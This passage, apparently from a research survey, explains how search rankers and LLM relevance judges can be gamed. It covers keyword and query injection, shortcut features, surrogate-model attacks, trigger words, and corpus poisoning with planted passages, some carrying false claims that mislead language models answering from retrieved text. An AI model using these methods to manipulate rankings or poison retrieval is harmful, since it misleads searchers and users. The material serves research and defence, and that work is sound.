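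A stricter prompt helped. It told GPT-4o not to give a 3 to passages with completely unrelated content, and perfect grades for ordinary sentence injection fell from about 42% to about 10%, averaged over positions and numbers of sentences. But GPT-4o's grades also moved further from those of human assessors. (The researchers trained separate detectors as well, with mixed results.)

Larger models did not consistently resist manipulation better than smaller ones. BGE-large resisted query injection somewhat better than BGE-base but was more vulnerable to sentence injection. MonoT5-large did worse than MonoT5-base on scrambled words, and GPT-4o gave perfect grades after sentence injection more than twice as often as the much smaller Llama.

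BM25 has an advantage against this kind of manipulation. Unless an unrelated sentence happens to contain a query word, adding it only makes the passage longer, which lowers its BM25 score, so BM25 would never rank the altered copy above the original. Adding a 15-word sentence to a passage of average length lowers the score from a query word that appears twice by about 7%. The fine-tuned E5 ranked the altered copy above the original in 23.1% of attempts when the sentence came at the end.

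MacAvaney and colleagues added a non-relevant sentence to the end of relevant passages. The added sentences came from passages that assessors had judged for the same query, so some may have been close to its subject. BM25 tended to score the original passages higher (−0.18), while BERT and T5 tended to score the longer versions higher (+0.13 and +0.27).

### Why GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave different results

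An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that query injection hardly works on LLM judges. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from four companies on TREC queries from 2021 and 2022. Passages that GPT-4o judged relevant but human assessors did not contained 81% of the query's words on average, against 71% for passages that both judged irrelevant. The other eight models showed the same pattern.

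The researchers then generated passages of 100 random words and inserted the query once, at a random position. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages a perfect grade. Scattering the query's words through the passage worked less often.

The difference from Tamber and Lin's result comes mainly from the model, since they reused the same basic prompt. Alaofi and colleagues got the 26% figure with a 2023 version of GPT-4, while Tamber and Lin tested the later GPT-4o. Alaofi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and, largely in agreement with Tamber and Lin, found it highly resilient, especially to random words.

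Prompts did affect the older model, GPT-4, which made fewer such mistakes when asked to explain its grade or to consider how useful the passage would be for a report. The basic prompt did well on the usual test, agreement with human assessors, so that test didn't reveal the weakness.

The studies also differed in the non-relevant text they used. Alaofi and colleagues inserted queries into random words and into real passages that a search had returned but that both the human assessor and the model had graded 0. These on-topic passages misled the models more often than random words did, although GPT-4 mostly raised their grade only to 1. Tamber and Lin used passages on unrelated subjects and counted only grades of 2 and 3, so their near-zero rates would not show a shift from 0 to 1.

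### Pages that are already close

Most site owners who stuff keywords do so on pages that are already roughly on topic, such as the counter passage, which explains how to hand in a prescription. Tamber and Lin ran a small test of this. They took passages that ranked fifth for a query and added the query once at the start. The altered passage rose to first place 54.6% of the time with BGE-large and 71.1% with MonoT5-large. GPT-4o's grade rose from 2 to 3 for 46.0% of passages and fell for about 6%.

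These rates are much higher than for random passages, and the edit is trivial. It is less clear whether the edit counts as gaming. A page that opens with the reader's question looks like any page with a sensible heading, and people may find it easier to use. But the edit adds no information, so it can easily lift a page above four others that answer the question better. A rule against it would also be hard to write, since neither the query nor the heading is spam.

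### Tests on newer models

Two experiments from 2026 tested newer open models as judges. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a query's words separately from the effect of an answer to it. They took passages that both people and the model had judged non-relevant and added one sentence to the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered the question without using either main word: "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan". Another mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as examples of words, and a third was the query itself.

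Most of the models gave the passages with an answer a 1 or a 2. The researchers treat this as a failure to recognise relevance, but a 2 seems fair for an otherwise unrelated passage with one odd sentence of answer. More strikingly, passages with the bare query instead often received a 3. Google's Gemma 3 gave most of these a perfect grade, so it graded the question above an answer in other words. Mistral and Qwen 3 were fairly resistant. Exact words therefore still have a special advantage with some recent models, but not necessarily with all. All four models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

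Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested two larger models in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*. Inserting the English query raised the share of overrated passages from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. The researchers also inserted the query in seven other languages. For GPT-OSS-20B, the Vietnamese version raised the share more than the English one did, to 31%.

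Unlike BM25, a model that matches by meaning can give a Vietnamese phrase credit for an English query, so an author now has many more phrases to stuff. A filter that looks for repeated query words won't find a translation or a paraphrase. Vo and colleagues found that a language model asked to remove planted text mostly left query phrases in place. When they told it to look for such phrases, it removed nearly all exact copies but still missed some reworded queries.

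Some rerankers also respond to words that have nothing to do with the query. MonoT5 receives the query and passage in a template that ends with the label "Relevant:", and it predicts whether the next word is "true" or "false". In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) repeated that label five times at the start of passages. On the 2019 TREC queries, this moved passages up by an average of 64 places out of 1,000 with the base version of MonoT5. The label didn't help with the largest version, but adding the word "important" raised passages by 42 places. BM25 was unaffected. The same edit can work on MonoT5 for every query, whereas an author stuffing a page for BM25 has to choose the words for each query.

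### Why pages still need the words

These experiments mostly test one model at a time. In practice, a reranker usually gets its candidates from a keyword search, often BM25, as *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) explains. Most of Google's candidates still come from its index of words.

Engineers have good reason to keep the word-matching stage. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared search methods on questions about company documents, where many wrong documents resembled the right one in meaning. Even after the researchers reworded the questions, BM25 scored 60% to 64% and dense retrieval scored 50% to 52%. Exact matching helps when a question contains a precise term that similar but wrong documents lack.

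This gives writers a reason to use the query's words but not to keep repeating them, because BM25 limits how much repetition can raise a score. The friend passage would probably rank higher if it included the word "medicine" once.

Google still forbids keyword stuffing. Its current policy covers filling a page with "keywords or numbers" to manipulate rankings, such as lists of phone numbers or blocks of text that name every city where the page is meant to rank. Google says that sites breaking its spam policies may rank lower or disappear from the results, although Mueller thought a page shouldn't be removed for stuffing alone. On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that these policies also apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

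The rule is weak evidence that stuffing still works, because people may keep trying a trick long after it has stopped working, but it does show that Google doesn't rely on semantic matching alone to deal with stuffed pages. The policy also bans mass-produced pages that make "little or no sense to a reader" but contain search keywords, which fairly describes the scrambled passages that dense retrievers ranked so highly. A Google spam system might catch such passages even if RankEmbed did not.

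Semantic matching seems to have made the crudest keyword stuffing much less effective, since an unrelated page is no longer likely to rank well just because it mentions the query once. Exact words still help, most of all on pages that are already on topic. Semantic matching also doesn't fully explain why the 1990s practice of repeating a keyword fifty times declined. BM25's limit on how much repeated words count and Google's early spam filters had already made that a poor strategy before RankBrain or BERT arrived.

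## Shortcut features inside neural rankers

A shortcut feature is a surface property that was associated with relevance in the training data and that raises a page's score even when the page is irrelevant. Engineers can look for an obvious trick such as repeating the query, but neural rankers also respond to less obvious properties, such as how early the answer appears or how smoothly the text reads. The evidence on shortcuts comes from laboratory tests of open models and a few commercial ones, not from live search engines.

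### How training creates a shortcut

The pairwise loss rewards a model for anything that separates better passages from worse ones. Suppose every training pair has one passage with its key sentence at the top and one with it further down, and raters prefer the first kind in 80% of pairs. A model that can detect only this property adds a weight $w$ to the score of the passage with the early key sentence. Its average loss is

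$$L(w) = -0.8\log\sigma(w) - 0.2\log\sigma(-w)$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(w) = 0.8$, which gives $w = \log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. The model now scores passages higher when the key sentence comes early, although the raters may have cared only about the answers. If they had preferred the passage with the early key sentence in exactly half of the pairs, $w$ would be $\log 1 = 0$.

A real model also processes the words, so position helps it mainly in pairs where it can't tell from the words which passage answers the question. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, derive a more general version of this result for dense retrievers' training losses. Any property that helps predict which passages raters marked as relevant can add to the score, roughly as a separate term beside the one for meaning.

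*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) notes that in MS MARCO, which many open rankers are trained on, relevant text tends to come near the beginning of a document. A model trained on such data can favor some pages regardless of the query, a tendency that *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) calls a relevance prior. This prior can be useful, and earlier researchers used a similar signal to discard low-quality passages with little loss in search quality. PageRank also scores pages without regard to the query, but Brin and Page chose what it rewards, whereas a neural ranker learns its prior from the training data.

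### Four shortcuts in dense retrievers

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested several shortcuts separately in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. They used Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which people have marked facts such as "Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich". A template turns each fact into a question, such as "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" They kept the questions that a single sentence in the article answers. This let them build pairs of documents that differed in one property and compare the scores a retriever gave them.

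Each test used 250 questions. To check whether a retriever favoured one kind of document, the researchers ran a paired t-test, which divides the average difference in score, $\bar d$, by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{250}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Values of $t$ above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. A large $t$ means the preference is consistent, but it doesn't measure how many places a page would gain in a real ranking.

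The six dense retrievers tended to favour all four properties in this table. The last column shows what the BM25 formula implies, because Fayyaz and colleagues did not test BM25.

| Property | Favoured document | Other document | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early position | Answer sentence comes first | Same sentence comes last | No preference |
| Brevity | Answer sentence alone | Answer sentence plus the article's other sentences | Same preference |
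| Literal match | Name as in the query ("Seyhun") | Another form of the name ("Houshang Seyhoun") | Same preference, but stronger |
| Repetition | Two extra sentences with the name | Two extra sentences without it | Same preference, up to a limit |

The preference for literal matches was strong, with $t$ at 14.4 for Contriever trained on MS MARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+, one of the best retrievers in the study. Repetition had a weaker effect than the other three properties. Whether a document contained an answer often mattered less than these surface properties, and Contriever trained without relevance labels did not favour documents with answers.

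Three of the four preferences are old weaknesses of BM25. BM25 is stricter about literal matches than a dense retriever. It does not count "Seyhoun" as a match for the query term "Seyhun", while a dense retriever may place the two names near each other.

Only the preference for early answers is new, because BM25 ignores where a word appears. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* measured this preference on questions about short passages, using a standard 0-to-100 score for ranking quality. A commercial OpenAI model scored 85.2 when the answer began in the first 100 characters, but 71.1 when it began after the first 500. BM25's score rose from 76.6 to 79.5 between the same two groups of questions. On longer passages, ColBERTv2 scored 88.7 for questions about the beginning and 64.3 for questions about the end.

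The three rerankers in the same study and NVIDIA's NV-Embed, a dense retriever, showed almost no position bias. A reranker could therefore correct the order of any pages it receives.

An author can exploit all four preferences without knowing which model ranks the page. Opening with the answer, cutting padding and using the searcher's spelling also help readers, and both documents in each of the four tests contain the answer. The preferences do more harm when they cause a model to rank a page without the answer above one that has it.

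### A foil that outranks the answer

To test this, Fayyaz and colleagues combined the shortcuts in a foil, a document that doesn't contain the answer. For the question of who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the 15-word foil gives the game's name twice, followed by a sentence about its mixed reviews. The competing document has a sentence that identifies Ubisoft as the publisher, placed between two copies of the same four sentences from an article about Isa, a town in Nigeria.

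The six retrievers chose the document with the answer for 0.4% (one question) to 2.4% of the 250 questions. ColBERT chose it for 7.6%, and ReasonIR, a much larger retriever built for questions that need reasoning, chose it for 8.0%.

These figures come from a test that made the competing document, which contains the answer, very hard to recognise. Few real pages bury an answer about a video game in eight sentences about a Nigerian town. BM25 would probably fail the test too. Suppose the competing document has 160 words, the average document has 100, and "publisher" and the three words of the game's name are equally rare. Under BM25, the foil scores 1.92 units for each word of the name, or about 5.8 in total. The competing document scores 0.80 for each of the four words, or about 3.2, and only if the engine matches "published" to "publisher". The foil test is therefore good evidence that dense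 retrievers can miss an answer, but not that they are easier to fool than BM25.

Fayyaz and colleagues then tested how well language models answer from the retrieved document. With a plain foil, GPT-4o and its smaller version did about as well as with no document. The researchers also created "poisoned" foils by adding a false answer, in this case that Electronic Arts had published the game. Five of the six retrievers ranked the poisoned foil above the real answer every time. Poisoned foils lowered a language model's accuracy by 34% compared with having no documents.

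GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when given the document with the real answer, despite the eight irrelevant sentences. It could find the answer that the retrievers had missed, but it also relied on a false one. The shortcuts get a page retrieved, and the false statement causes most of the harm.

### Earlier probes of rerankers

MacAvaney and colleagues had already found in 2020 that neural rerankers respond to properties that BM25 ignores. When they shuffled the words of relevant passages, BERT (−0.66) and T5 (−0.85) usually favoured the originals, while BM25 scored 0. This sensitivity to word order should help against spam made of scattered words, although later tests showed that gibberish could still rank well when the query was placed before it.

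The rerankers also resisted a mild form of keyword stuffing. MacAvaney and colleagues used software to predict what people might search for and added those terms to the end of each passage. BM25 scored the longer versions higher (+0.33), but BERT (−0.22) and T5 (−0.47) tended to score the originals higher.

Writing style had a smaller effect. The researchers compared sentences from English fluency tests with versions that fluent speakers had corrected. BERT (+0.10) and T5 (+0.12) slightly favoured the corrected versions, while BM25 had almost no preference (+0.03). An author could exploit this with a grammar checker, though readers would benefit too. The effect of formality was less predictable. T5 favoured formal answers to questions about entertainment (+0.19), while BERT favoured informal answers to questions about family life (−0.13 for the formal versions).

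The brevity shortcut did not show up clearly in these rerankers. Among passages with the same total number of query words, BM25 tended to favour the shorter ones (−0.35 for longer passages), but BERT (−0.07) and T5 (+0.04) hardly cared. Brevity therefore seems to be a weakness of dense retrievers more than of neural rankers in general. (Reward models for chatbots tend to favour long text instead.)

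### Text written by language models

Neural rankers show a stronger preference for text written by language models. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had Llama 2 rewrite every document in two collections. The prompt was only "Please rewrite the following text", so the model had no information about the queries. The researchers then searched the rewrites and the human originals together. They and their colleagues compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was which, and judged the two texts equally relevant in nearly every pair.

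The table shows how often a relevant document of each kind ranked first on SciFact, the collection of scientific claims. The last two models rerank BM25's top 100 results.

| Model | Human original first (%) | Llama 2 rewrite first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Contriever | 24.0 | 31.0 |
| ANCE | 15.3 | 24.7 |
| TAS-B | 20.0 | 31.7 |
| MiniLM | 21.3 | 32.7 |
| MonoT5 | 19.7 | 39.7 |

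Dai and colleagues express the gap as a percentage of the average of the two figures. For MonoT5, that is $(19.7 - 39.7)/29.7$, or −67%. The gap shrinks to −11% when the measure covers the top five results. Each rewrite competes with a near-copy of itself, so a small difference in score can decide which ranks first. The preference is real, but it wouldn't necessarily lift a machine-written page above a clearly better one.

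BM25, by contrast, tended to rank human-written documents above the Llama rewrites, but it favored neither over the other when the rewrites came from ChatGPT. A possible reason for the Llama result is that human-written queries share more words with human-written documents. But *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that word-matching methods differ in which kind of text they favor, and that nobody had explained why.

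This shortcut may be the easiest to exploit. An author needs only a chatbot and a one-sentence prompt, and doesn't need to know the query or the ranker. A rewrite that changes only the style is gaming if its purpose is to gain rank, but readers would have no reason to object to it. Knowing the ranker can increase the gain, as Nachimovsky and colleagues found when Llama both rewrote and ranked the pages.

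### Why rankers might prefer it

The first explanation was that neural rankers and language models have similar designs and training. Dai and colleagues found that the rewrites had lower perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict their words more easily. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argued that retrievers score such predictable text too highly.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, disputed this. Earlier tests had used models already trained on MS MARCO, so they also tested versions from before that training. Before training on MS MARCO, Contriever favoured human text on SciFact by 20%, using the same measure as Dai and colleagues. Afterwards, it favoured machine text by 26%. Other models strongly favoured either human or machine text before this training, depending on the collection.

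Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, but their results are less consistent than that. They tested four models on two collections, and after training, machine text came first more often than human text in seven of the eight cases. In three of the eight, however, training had moved the model towards human text, usually from an extreme starting point.

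Their clearest result comes from changing the source of the training documents. Contriever favoured human text by 96% after training on human-written Wikipedia passages, and machine text by 50% after training on Llama's rewrites of the same collection. The researchers also checked whether a retriever gives the higher score to the text in a pair that is more predictable to it. This happened about half the time or less, as expected if predictability didn't matter, and 42% of the time for Contriever on SciFact.

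Huang and colleagues agree that relevance training is a major cause, and they tested it more widely. Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 collections, although nine of the 70 differences could be due to chance. General-purpose embedding models, which learn from a wider mix of data, showed no consistent bias, and one of them strongly favoured human text on most collections. A site owner therefore can't assume that a particular engine will rank machine text higher.

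The two studies disagree more about predictability. Huang and colleagues found that the passages raters had marked as relevant in MS MARCO were more predictable than the rest and used slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a model that learned these cues from human text would favour the rewrites too. But across 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and score was at most 0.033 in magnitude, so predictability alone would explain only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. It may be one of many small cues, and nobody has yet identified the rest.

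### How much better data can remove

If training data creates shortcuts, better data might remove them. The best evidence concerns position bias. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) generated questions about the beginning, middle or end of Wikipedia articles. They trained eight language models as retrievers on four sets of about 41,000 questions each. Three sets each had answers in only one part of the article, and the fourth was balanced.

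Every model learned to favour the answer position in its training data. After training on early answers, Qwen3 scored 0.67 on early answers and 0.41 on late ones. After training on late answers, it scored 0.42 and 0.70 respectively. Balanced training data narrowed the gap between a model's best and worst positions. As a share of the model's best score, the gap was 56% to 87% smaller than with the worst one-sided set. For GPT-2, it fell from 59% to 8%. This fits the calculation above, in which a balanced set of pairs gives position no weight.

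However, a company that chose its retriever by standard tests might keep the shortcut of favouring early text. On three common test collections, the models trained on beginnings averaged 0.393 and the balanced ones 0.345. Two of these collections have most of their answers near the beginning, so the shortcut works well there. The balanced models did better on SciFact, where the answers are more spread out. On the real web, an engine that dropped the shortcut would rank honest pages somewhat less well but would be better protected against authors who exploit it.

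Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried to remove the preference for machine text. Their standard training contrasts each good passage with good answers to other queries and with a near miss found by search. When they left out the near misses, all the passages came from the same well-written pool, so style was less useful for telling them apart. On a scale where −1 means only machine text reaches the top five, the average preference weakened from −0.097 to −0.023, but the retrievers also became worse at ranking.

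Their other repair needs no retraining. They averaged the difference between the vectors of machine rewrites and human originals over 1,100 pairs, which gave a direction $n$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from every passage vector $v$:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot n)\,n$$

On five collections, this left 10% to 67% of the original preference, depending on the retriever. It also worked in most cases on text from a newer model, Qwen3, although the researchers had calculated the direction from Llama 2's rewrites.

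These results support the view that shortcuts are partly faults of training. But the researchers had to identify each shortcut before they could balance the data or find the direction to remove, so these repairs don't help with shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Better data may not be enough to fix the preference for short documents, which Fayyaz and colleagues suspect comes from compressing a whole document into one vector, where unrelated sentences dilute the answer. None of these studies let document authors respond to the repaired models, so none shows which property those authors would exploit next.

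## Attacks computed against neural rankers

A computed attack lets an author exploit a shortcut in a neural ranker without first knowing that it exists. The attacker's software tries changes to a page, measures or estimates how each one affects the ranker's score, and keeps the best. It can find wording that works even if nobody understands why. Attackers had little need for such a search against BM25, because anyone who reads the formula can see which words to add.

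Researchers have tested such attacks on open models and public text collections. The results show how far someone can manipulate a single ranker, but not how well the same attacks would work on Google.

### How software searches for text

Training a ranker adjusts its parameters while the text stays fixed, but an attacker can keep the parameters fixed and change the text. The attacker's software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows which way to move each word's vector to raise the page's score.

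A word can't move slightly, since there may be no word at the new position. A technique called HotFlip instead estimates what would happen if one whole word replaced another. If the old word has the vector $e_{old}$, the new one has $e_{new}$ and the gradient is $g$, the change in score is roughly

$$\Delta s \approx (e_{new} - e_{old}) \cdot g$$

Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and the current word's vector is (0.2, 0.5). A candidate at (0.6, 0.3) should raise the score by $2 \times 0.4 + (-1) \times (-0.2) = 1$, while one at (0.3, 0.9) should lower it by 0.2. A single matrix multiplication gives an estimate for every word in the model's vocabulary. The estimates are rough, so the software checks the most promising candidates by running the model on them.

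### White-box access, black-box access and surrogates

This calculation requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters, as anyone who downloads an open model does. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit queries and see the output. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes black-box attackers who see each page's score from those who see only the order of the results, which is all a public search engine shows.

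An attacker with only black-box access to a ranker can use white-box methods by training a surrogate model. The attacker sends the ranker many queries, records the rankings and trains the surrogate to reproduce them. Because the attacker knows the surrogate's parameters, they can use its gradients to choose changes to a document's text, then try the changed text on the original ranker. This works if the two models respond similarly to changes in the text.

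In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) measured how good such a copy can be. Their target was MiniLM, a small open reranker trained on MS MARCO. They collected its rankings for thousands of queries and kept 29 results from each, giving 406 ordered pairs of passages per query. They then trained a BERT model on about 2.7 million of these pairs with a pairwise loss, using the target's ordering in place of human judgements.

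On average, the copy's top ten results shared about 77% of their passages with the target's. Two BERT rankers that the researchers trained the same way from different random starting points shared 75%, so the copy was about as close to its target as a second training run would have been. The copy had already been trained to rank on a separate set of questions, but a version without that training still reached 72%.

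MiniLM was easy to copy in one respect, because it ranked passages using only their text and the query, and these copies had access to both.

### Replacing words with synonyms

PRADA, an attack by Wu and colleagues, replaces words on a page with synonyms to raise its rank. It trains a surrogate model of the ranker and uses the surrogate's gradients to find the words that affect the page's score most. For each of those words, it chooses a synonym that should raise the score, submits the edited page to the real ranker and keeps the synonym only if the page rises.

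In an invented example, the software edits the counter passage, which explains how to hand in a prescription. It might change "hand" to "pass" and keep the change because the passage moves from 14th to 12th. If replacing "staff" with "workers" then drops the passage to 13th, the software restores "staff". Neither edit would change the passage's BM25 score, because none of these words is in the pharmacy query.

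Wu and colleagues attacked a BERT reranker on MS MARCO with PRADA, a method that uses the model's rankings but not its scores. They targeted pages ranked between 11th and 100th. PRADA raised the rankings of 96.7% of long documents by changing 4.0% of their words, and of 91.4% of short passages by changing 7.8%.

However, they counted any rise as a success, even a single place. An edit that moved pages up or down at random would succeed about half the time. Replacing the first 50 words of a document with random words raised it 65.9% of the time. Keyword stuffing, which overwrote part of the text with words from the query, raised 93.1% of documents and 99.5% of passages. PRADA did slightly better than stuffing on documents and worse on passages, so its main advantage was changing far fewer words and keeping the text readable.

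The gradients also seem to have mattered less than the trial and error. Replacing the calculated direction with a random one lowered the success rate on documents only from 96.7% to 94.7%. Swapping all the chosen words at once, without the synonym list or the checks against the real ranker, lowered it to 39.6%. An attacker who couldn't test up to 50 edits on each document would probably do much worse.

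A later test suggests that the gains in rank are small. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, ran PRADA against MiniLM on passages initially ranked between 51st and 100th. PRADA raised 59.8% of them, but only 1.2% reached the top ten.

### Inserting a trigger

A trigger is a short piece of software-generated text added to a page, usually at the start, to raise its score. In an invented example, a shop selling cold remedies might add "relative someone pharmacy storm" to the top of its page and rise from 80th to 3rd for a pharmacy query. The software may choose words unrelated to the query if they raise the score.

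Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, tested triggers with white-box access to BERT rerankers. For each query, they took the top 100 results and tried to promote those in the lower half. Three added words moved short passages from below 50th into the top three on average. Long web documents were harder to move, but seven words still produced more than 90% of the largest possible rise. Randomly chosen words had much less effect. The start of the text was by far the most sensitive position, which fits the preference for early text that other researchers have found in dense retrievers.

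About half of the words the software chose came from the query, so these attacks were partly a very efficient form of keyword stuffing. Among the rest, words about natural disasters, such as "tornadoes", helped with many unrelated queries. Wang and colleagues also searched for one set of five words that would work for every query. The set they found, which included "childbirth" and "Wikipedia", was less effective than words chosen for each query but still moved pages a long way in the rankings. The researchers found that such words were neither common in the collection nor closely associated with relevance, and they couldn't explain their effect.

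Other words, such as "acceptable", lowered a page's score. A site owner can't normally edit a competitor's page, but could post these words in the public comments or reviews that many pages display.

Liu and colleagues used their surrogate to build triggers that read more like ordinary text. At each step, their software chose the next word $w$ of the trigger by maximizing

$$\text{ranking score} + \lambda_1 \log P(w) + \lambda_2 f$$

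where $P(w)$ is a language model's estimate of how likely the trigger is as English with that word added, and $f$ measures how well the trigger fits with the rest of the passage. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much rank the attacker will give up for smoother text. The paper reports that these triggers raised nearly 98% of passages ranked between 995th and 1,000th, and moved nearly 40% of them into the top 100.

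Bigdeli and colleagues got much weaker results when they ran the same method on MiniLM with the published code and settings. It raised 80.1% of passages from the bottom of the list, but only 0.4% reached the top 50. Passages that started between 51st and 100th fell by three places on average. The top 50 is a stricter target than the top 100, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. They were comparing older methods with their own, so they had little reason to make the older ones perform well. Still, the difference is a reason not to rely on a success rate that only an attack's inventors have reported.

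### Poisoning a collection

Word substitutions and most triggers promote one page for one query. In corpus poisoning, the attacker adds new passages built to appear in the results for many queries, including some the attacker has never seen. The closest older technique is copying a dictionary into a page.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, attacked dense retrievers with white-box access. They sorted training queries into groups with similar vectors and built one passage of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) for each group. HotFlip changed a token at a time to raise the passage's average score over the group:

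$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \cdot p = \bar{q} \cdot p$$

Here $q_i$ are the vectors of the $n$ queries, $p$ is the passage's vector and $\bar{q}$ is the average query. The equation shows that a passage only has to match the average query, not any real one.

Suppose the pharmacy query has the vector (0.6, 0.8), as before, and "can my sister collect my tablets" has (0.8, 0.6). A passage of gibberish with the vector (0.71, 0.71) scores about 0.99 for both queries, while the friend passage, which answers the pharmacy query, scores only 0.96 for it. Some retrievers let vectors have different lengths. If the gibberish had a vector twice as long, it would score 1.98 for both queries, more than any passage with a vector of length 1 could.

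The results varied widely between retrievers. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage appeared in a query's top 20 results. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with 2.6 million passages to search, a single planted passage succeeded for 84.2% of new queries against the original Contriever. Against a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, one passage succeeded for only 0.5%, but 50 succeeded for 80.9%. Against DPR, another dense retriever, 50 passages succeeded for 18.8%. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded for at least half of the queries against each of the five retrievers in the main test.

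The passages also worked on other subjects. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions succeeded for 94.1% of queries in a collection of financial questions. But the researchers tested this only on the original Contriever, the weakest of the five, so the figure doesn't describe dense retrievers in general.

An attacker could use such a passage to deliver a message. Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed claim that the government was poisoning people with chemtrails and let the software choose the rest. Ten of these passages reached the top 20 for 59.6% of queries, again with the original Contriever.

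In the same experiment, attacks on BM25 had a success rate of 0%, but the search for attack passages seems to have been poor. It produced passages such as the word "what" repeated 50 times. Under the BM25 formula, the fiftieth copy of a word on a page of average length adds about 0.001 units, while the first copy of a new word adds 1. Swapping one "what" for almost any other word from the queries would have raised the average score. A better search would probably still have had limited success, because new queries often depend on a rare name or term that 50 words are unlikely to include. BM25 probably resists this kind of attack better than the early dense retrievers, though an author who knows the query can game it just by copying the query onto the page.

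### How current retrievers fare

Many newer dense retrievers start from large language models, which have far more parameters than BERT. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these retrievers and two older ones with a more efficient version of HotFlip, again using white-box access and 50-token passages. The table gives the percentage of new queries for which at least one of 50 planted passages reached the top 20.

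| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Older designs* | | | |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| *Built on large language models* | | | |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

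All six newer models were much harder to poison than Contriever, and most were harder than BGE-M3. With ten planted passages, the attack succeeded for at most 16% of queries against any newer model on any collection, compared with 49% to 94% against Contriever. Within a family, larger models seem to be more resistant. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, 50 passages succeeded for 25.1% of queries with the smallest Qwen3 retriever and 11.0% with the largest. Training for questions that need reasoning had no consistent effect, as the gap between ReasonIR and ReasonEmbed shows.

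Li and colleagues link Contriever's weakness to its use of the dot product, which gives longer vectors higher scores. The other seven retrievers use cosine similarity, which ignores length, so doubling the vector in the example above would not raise its score. The dot product can't be the whole explanation, because DPR also uses it and was much harder to poison than Contriever in Zhong and colleagues' test.

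A low figure in the table means that this search found few passages that worked, but better ones may exist. The search made a large difference against Contriever, where Zhong and colleagues' version of the attack succeeded for 34.9% of MS MARCO queries with 50 passages and the newer version succeeded for 89.3%. Li and colleagues couldn't explain GTE's zeros, and its developers haven't published the details of its training.

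Poisoned passages rarely worked on any retriever except the one they were built for. Li and colleagues tested the passages made for each retriever on every other retriever, and the success rate was always below 1%. Zhong and colleagues had found a success rate below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, which differ only in their additional training. This suggests that an engine could disable existing poisoned passages by retraining its retriever, at least until attackers built new ones.

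Neither study tried a surrogate trained to imitate the target, though attacks computed on one would probably transfer better. Li and colleagues left it out partly because training good copies of several large retrievers is expensive, and a poor copy would make the targets look safer than they are. An attacker would have to pay to copy only one target.

### Fluent sentences written by language models

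The newest attacks add a normal sentence to the page without changing the existing text. For the pharmacy query, the shop selling cold remedies might open its page with "Families often arrange medicines for one another through their local pharmacy in winter." This invented sentence doesn't answer the question and wouldn't look strange to most readers, but it brings the page closer to the query's subject.

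EMPRA, a 2026 method by Bigdeli and other colleagues, produces such sentences by starting from the vector of a sentence on the page, moving it in steps towards the query, and turning the result back into text. *Led to Mislead* introduces CRAFT, which trains a language model to write them. First, a model writes candidate sentences and revises them for up to five rounds, based on how far each one moves the page in a ranker's results. The researchers then train a second model on the best results, and train it further on pairs of sentences, one that got a page into the top ten and one that narrowly failed to. This is similar to how Mordo and colleagues trained a model to win ranking contests, except that CRAFT's sentences must not answer the query.

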